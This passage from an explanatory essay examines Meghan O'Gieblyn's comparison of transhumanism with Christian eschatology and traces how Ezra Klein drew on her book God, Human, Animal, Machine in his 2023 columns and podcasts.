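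Transhumanists usually trace their ideas to sources other than Christianity. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* covers the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, Francis Bacon and the Enlightenment, and O'Gieblyn complains that such histories leave religion out. But Pico and Bacon were religious, and O'Gieblyn could have made much of her case from the transhumanists' own list. Bostrom quotes Pico's promise that people can "rise again to the superior orders whose life is divine", which in Pico's text God makes to Adam. Bacon thought science could repair some of what humanity lost in the Fall.

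A shared wish to escape death could also explain some of the likeness. The *Epic of Gilgamesh*, in which a king seeks immortality, is far older than Christianity. O'Gieblyn's best answer is that the wish may be universal, but the expectation of a final transformation still needs its own explanation, because the ancient Greeks mostly saw history as a cycle of rising and falling civilisations. Coeckelbergh (2026) seems right to allow for both causes in *Artificial Religion*, which traces ideas about AI to Western religious culture as well as to universal human longings.

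### Does a religious origin matter?

A belief can have a religious origin and still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory because it sounded like Genesis. Evidence from telescopes showed that they were wrong.

O'Gieblyn doesn't claim to refute transhumanism in her 2017 *n+1* essay. Near the end, she meets Christopher Benek, a Christian transhumanist, and realises she had hoped he would give her a way back to her faith. She then watches joggers crossing a bridge and wonders whether their hope of putting off death is "rooted in delusion". But she also asks whether giving in to "the cold realities of materialism" would be any more virtuous, and she leaves the question open.

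By 2024 she had become more critical. She told The Nation that predictions about technology come from "a lot of wishful thinking" and from inherited stories. If she is right, transhumanists' confidence is poor evidence for their predictions, though the predictions could still come true. She also suggested that there may be something beautiful in human limits, including death. Transhumanists call this attitude "deathism" and think it is itself wishful thinking, which people adopted as a consolation when they had no alternative.

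Transhumanists mainly reply that, unlike religion, they offer mechanisms rather than faith. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* describes the movement as a philosophy of life, like secular humanism or Confucianism, without "any supernatural or physically transcendent belief". This reply has some merit. In 2024 scientists published a map of the connections in a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many, and a map is not a working mind, but anyone can see how far the project has got, which isn't possible with the Second Coming.

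Still, a mechanism that exists only in outline may never work. The physicist Adam Becker, whom *Technological Salvation* quotes, also describes a "dream of technology as salvation from all threats", but in *More Everything Forever* (2025) he argues that much of the technology is implausible. Unlike a resemblance to Christianity, an argument like that could refute transhumanism.

Not all transhumanists expect an end of history. Max More has long doubted that there will be one abrupt turning point, and in August 2025 he published an essay called "The Non-Singular Singularity" in *Extropic Thoughts*. O'Gieblyn's parallel with the end times fits Kurzweil much better than it fits More.

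Kurzweil seems not to mind the comparison. He emailed O'Gieblyn to say he had liked her essay. He told her that people can describe anything transcendent only in metaphors, and that religious people use pre-modern metaphors while he uses technological ones. She took him to mean that they were all talking about the same thing. He later sent her a signed copy of his book.

### The same hopes in talk of AGI

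Transhumanism seemed out of date to O'Gieblyn when she was writing her book in 2019 and 2020. In April 2024 she told The Nation that she "didn't expect it to come back so soon". She had recognised it in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, and in the excitement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do everything people can. She told Nautilus that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk are "essentially trying to create a god".

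Her most useful criticism is of the belief that AGI is inevitable. Developers treat it as the next stage of evolution, she says, and many people who dislike it accept it anyway, as though someone had already decided the future. She recognises the attitude because she grew up with predestination. She argues that if no God is directing history, people are responsible for what they build and can choose to build something else. This would be a good point even if transhumanism had nothing to do with Christianity.

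In a broader accusation, the philosopher Émile Torres groups transhumanism, longtermism and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL and, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), links them to all the leading AI companies. Altman, for example, has credited the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, and has said that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". These statements are better evidence of influence than the history of a word. But Yudkowsky now campaigns against building AGI, so a shared background isn't enough to predict what someone will conclude about it.

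Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, defends transhumanism by accepting the comparison. In *A False Account of Transhumanism* (2024), he agrees with an earlier critic that transhumanism often functions as "misrecognized religion", but sees nothing wrong with that, since almost everyone hopes for a better world. In *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism* (2026), he argues for taking science seriously "without reducing everything to science". O'Gieblyn told Wenger that she doesn't always agree with Christian transhumanists but admires them for trying to reconcile transhumanist technologies with their faith. She said she is more sceptical of "stone-cold materialists" who expect to live forever in the cloud.

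## What did Klein take from the book?

Klein credits O'Gieblyn with the idea that people who compare computers with minds end up comparing their own minds with computers. He also quotes her on how, now that machines reason so well, people have begun to see feeling and perception, which they share with animals, as what makes them human. He did both in March and April 2023. He doesn't seem to have used her comparison of transhumanism with Christianity, and his views on what to do about AI come mostly from other people.

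### The March 2023 column

Klein's earliest known citation of O'Gieblyn's book is in his column *This Changes Everything*, which the Times published on 12 March 2023, two days before OpenAI released GPT-4. He calls the book "brilliant" and quotes it three times.

Klein first quotes O'Gieblyn on why neural networks are so hard to explain. She writes that a printout of everything a network does between input and output would run to billions of arithmetic operations, and nobody could understand it. For a large language model, "billions" is too low. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights and performs about two operations with each of them for every word or piece of a word it produces, which comes to about 350 billion operations. At sixty operations to a page, printing them would take nearly six billion pages.

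Klein uses this to support his claim that "We do not understand these systems, and it's not clear we even can." The quotation supports less than that. A record of how every molecule in a river moved would also be useless to read, but engineers understand rivers well enough to build dams. Understanding usually means finding a simpler description, and researchers have since found some for parts of language models, such as the patterns for single concepts that Lindsey planted in his experiment at Anthropic.

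The other two quotations come from O'Gieblyn's passage about animals and machines, including her joke that any gods would be laughing at the inconsistency of human logic. Klein uses the passage to explain why he thinks the stakes of AI are metaphysical as well as material and social, but he changes its point slightly. O'Gieblyn is making fun of how people already comfort themselves by insisting that true consciousness lies in feeling. Klein is predicting how people will cope when he says we "may soon find ourselves taking metaphysical shelter" there. He adds that AI doesn't share these qualities "so far", so he isn't sure the shelter will last.

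Klein concludes that society must either adapt much faster or make an enforceable collective decision to slow AI down, but this practical conclusion doesn't depend on O'Gieblyn. He relies on Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, for the speed of change. Christiano thought AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, or possibly months. Klein bases the danger on a 2022 survey of AI experts, whose median estimate was a 10 percent chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI, with extinction or something similarly bad as the result. He also quotes the safety researcher Katja Grace, who found it odd that people think they could build a "god-machine" but not coordinate to slow down.

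Even the religious imagery in the column comes from outside the book. Klein describes AI development as an act of summoning, an image he takes from his fellow columnist Ross Douthat. He then reports that many developers feel a responsibility to usher a new form of intelligence into the world. This is close to what O'Gieblyn found in Kurzweil, and Klein could naturally have cited her here. He presents it instead as something he learned by asking Bay Area developers why they work on a technology they think could end in calamity.

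### The listener-questions episode

Klein discussed the book at more length in *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show from 7 April 2023. He answered listeners' questions with Rogé Karma, the show's senior editor. The passage on O'Gieblyn probably falls under the topic described in the episode notes as what AI systems are "unveiling about what it means to be human".

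New Savanna's *Ezra Klein reflects on AI* (2023), a blog post from the next day, reproduces much of his answer, in which he calls *God, Human, Animal, Machine* a "truly fantastic book". The publisher's page for O'Gieblyn uses the same words as a blurb, so the publisher probably took them from the podcast.

Klein starts with a complaint he has heard from critics of AI, that people are dehumanizing themselves to fit their own metaphors. He credits O'Gieblyn with the point that metaphors are "bidirectional", and explains it much as she does.

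His example comes from Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning they string words together by probability without understanding them. Sam Altman had replied, in Klein's paraphrase, that we're all stochastic parrots. Klein applies the idea to himself. He didn't consciously choose his next word, so perhaps something in him generated it, as a language model would.

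This is a weak argument, and Klein doesn't endorse it. He can't observe how he finds a word, but that is compatible with almost any theory of how he finds it. People aren't conscious of how they judge distances either, and it doesn't follow that they do it the way a camera does.

O'Gieblyn makes a stronger claim than Klein attributes to her. In *I Bark, Therefore I Am*, she says that when a metaphor turns out to be inadequate, people sometimes keep it and change their idea of the thing it describes. For example, a philosopher attached to the comparison between people and computers may decide that people, like computers, have no consciousness. Klein comes close to this claim when he says that people who think of themselves as word generators have made their own inner experience worthless, but he attributes that complaint to people in philosophy and linguistics generally.

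Klein then turns from metaphors to jobs. "We make human beings act as machines all the time," he says. He mentions assembly lines, young lawyers producing documents, and marketing copy, which he has written himself. Because employers need someone to do such work, they tell people it is creative or meaningful. People congratulate a lawyer who works 80 hours a week, but ask someone who spends her days in the park with friends when she is going to do something with her life. Klein suspects that these values will eventually look "incredibly sick". He thinks that over 25 to 150 years, AI might help bring about what he calls a "rehumanization", in which people value things they don't currently organize their lives around.

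This conclusion is Klein's own, and it reverses O'Gieblyn's explanation. She thinks people come to see themselves as machines because of how they talk about machines, while Klein thinks employers were already treating people as machines, regardless of how anyone talked. The history of the computer supports him, since Turing modelled his machine on people who calculated by following fixed rules. If Klein is right, better metaphors won't help much unless the jobs change too.

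The idea is much older than either of them. Adam Smith worried in 1776 that a man who spent his life on a few simple operations would become stupid, and Marx and Engels wrote in 1848 that the factory worker had become an appendage of the machine. Klein's more immediate source may be the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. In his February 2023 column *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We’re Not Talking About*, Klein recalls Chiang telling him that most fears about AI are "best understood as fears about capitalism".

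Klein doesn't think rehumanization will happen automatically. If society treats people as useless once AI has taken over their jobs, he says, the result will be "a punishment we inflict on people" so that the owners of AI can make more money. He cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson for the view that this is a choice.

After the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that villagers borrowed fewer library books, though they had far more time to read. This is some evidence that free time isn't enough, but the villagers were also very poor, so their experience supports Klein's warning about impoverishing people more than it counts against his hope.

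Klein also discussed John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", which predicted a working week of about fifteen hours within a century. Klein said that Keynes's mistake doesn't show that values never change, and that religions have caused many of the changes. His example was Shabbat, the Jewish day of rest, which he sees as a profound critique of the economy's values. He admitted that he had "completely imbibed" those values himself. Here Klein does connect AI with religion, but he is interested in what religions could teach people about the value of a life, whereas O'Gieblyn looks for what technologists have inherited from religion without noticing.

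### Two other podcasts that spring

Klein was also a guest that day on *Hard Fork*, the Times' technology podcast, in the episode *A.I. Vibe Check With Ezra Klein + Kevin Tries Phone Positivity* (2023). The episode notes list O'Gieblyn's book as additional reading, with no indication of who brought it up. It was probably Klein, because the notes also list the 2022 expert survey and an argument that natural selection favours AI over humans, both of which are in the notes to his own episode.

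The book appears again in the notes to *The Culture Creating A.I. Is Weird. Here’s Why That Matters*, the 2 May 2023 episode of The Ezra Klein Show. Guests on the show recommend books, and this time the recommendation came from the guest, Erik Davis, a historian of the Californian counterculture, rather than from Klein. Davis listed O'Gieblyn's book first, followed by Mike Jay's *Psychonauts* and the podcast *Weird Studies*. It was an obvious choice for him, since his own book *TechGnosis* is about myth and mysticism in the information age.

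Klein had already quoted Davis in the March column for the idea that weird things depart from informed expectations and challenge established explanations. The notes to their conversation also mention "The Merge", Altman's essay about humans merging with machines, so this episode may have come closer than the others to O'Gieblyn's work on transhumanism.

### Similar ideas without her name

On 27 June 2023, Klein returned to the question about animals and machines in *How ‘Being Animal’ Could Help Us Be Better Humans*, an interview with the environmental philosopher Melanie Challenger on The Ezra Klein Show. The episode's notes include the question of what it means to be human when machines surpass people in intelligence, the standard people chose for themselves. Klein had quoted O'Gieblyn on this about three months earlier, so her book may have helped prompt the interview. But the notes don't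 mention her, and Challenger had made her own case in *How to Be Animal*.

O'Gieblyn is suspicious of the sudden interest in animal qualities, while Challenger thinks people should have valued them all along. Challenger points out that love, childbirth and the pleasure of eating a meal are "demonstrably animal".

Challenger has a good answer to O'Gieblyn's joke about the gods, because she isn't looking for something that makes humans superior. A meal with friends is worth having whether or not a machine could enjoy one. Klein's remarks in April about spending time in the park fit this view better than O'Gieblyn's.

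Klein made a related criticism of how people think about thinking in *Beyond the ‘Matrix’ Theory of the Mind*, a column he also recorded for his podcast in 2023. The title refers to the film *The Matrix*, in which characters plug a cable into their necks and instantly know kung fu. In a later podcast conversation, which *Matrix Theory of Mind* transcribes in part, Klein says many people imagine learning this way, as downloading information into the brain. He thinks they overlook what happens while a person spends hours with a book, thinking about it and connecting it with other things.

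This is narrower than O'Gieblyn's criticism of the computer metaphor, though it sounds similar. Klein objects to comparing learning to copying a file. A functionalist could agree with him, since neural networks don't learn by copying files either. The column's podcast notes recommend his interviews with Maryanne Wolf on reading, Cal Newport on work and Gary Marcus on the limits of AI, as well as the April episode, which mentions O'Gieblyn.

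### Klein on AI in 2025 and 2026

Klein's closest later echo of O'Gieblyn is from December 2025, in *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I*, an episode of the AI podcast The Last Invention. He said the key question is "how the AI changes us", as well as how AI itself changes. That remark would also fit her point that metaphors are bidirectional. But he also said that the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to do what people want, is "first and foremost markets and geopolitics and corporations", which is much closer to Chiang's view.

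The Ezra Klein Show has also devoted an episode to consciousness, and its notes list Nagel's paper on bats and Seth's *Being You*. Both bear directly on O'Gieblyn's argument about machine minds, but they are so well known that Klein and his guest didn't need her book to find them.

Klein's conversation with Arvind Narayanan on 9 October 2026 opens with a different question. According to The New York Times's description, they discuss whether AI is "a kind of 'alien mind'", perhaps even a new species, or a technology enough like earlier ones for history to be a guide. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue for the second view in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". The description doesn't mention O'Gieblyn, and no evidence has been found that she was discussed.

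Klein had been thinking about this since at least April 2023, when he said he saw AI less as a normal technology than as a "hyper object". The term comes from the philosopher Timothy Morton, who uses it for things, such as global warming, that are too spread out in space and time for anyone to see whole.

Narayanan and O'Gieblyn both think people who talk about AI should pay more attention to history. She looks mainly to theology and philosophy, and he to earlier technologies such as electricity. They could both be right, because nobody could learn from the history of electric motors whether a machine is conscious, or from theology how quickly companies will adopt it.

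Klein also talked with the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro in 2026 about *Klara and the Sun*. No mention of O'Gieblyn in that conversation has turned up either, though the novel deals with many of the same subjects as her book. Its narrator, Klara, is a solar-powered robot who keeps a sick girl called Josie company. Klara treats the Sun as a kind of god and begs it to heal Josie. Josie's mother hopes that Klara can imitate Josie well enough to continue her if she dies, which raises much the same problem as Ruth's upload. Klara eventually decides that this would have failed, because what was special about Josie was in the people who loved her.

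Ishiguro's novel came out in March 2021, five months before *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, so he can't have taken any of this from O'Gieblyn's book. Klein, too, could have arrived at some of her themes without her help.
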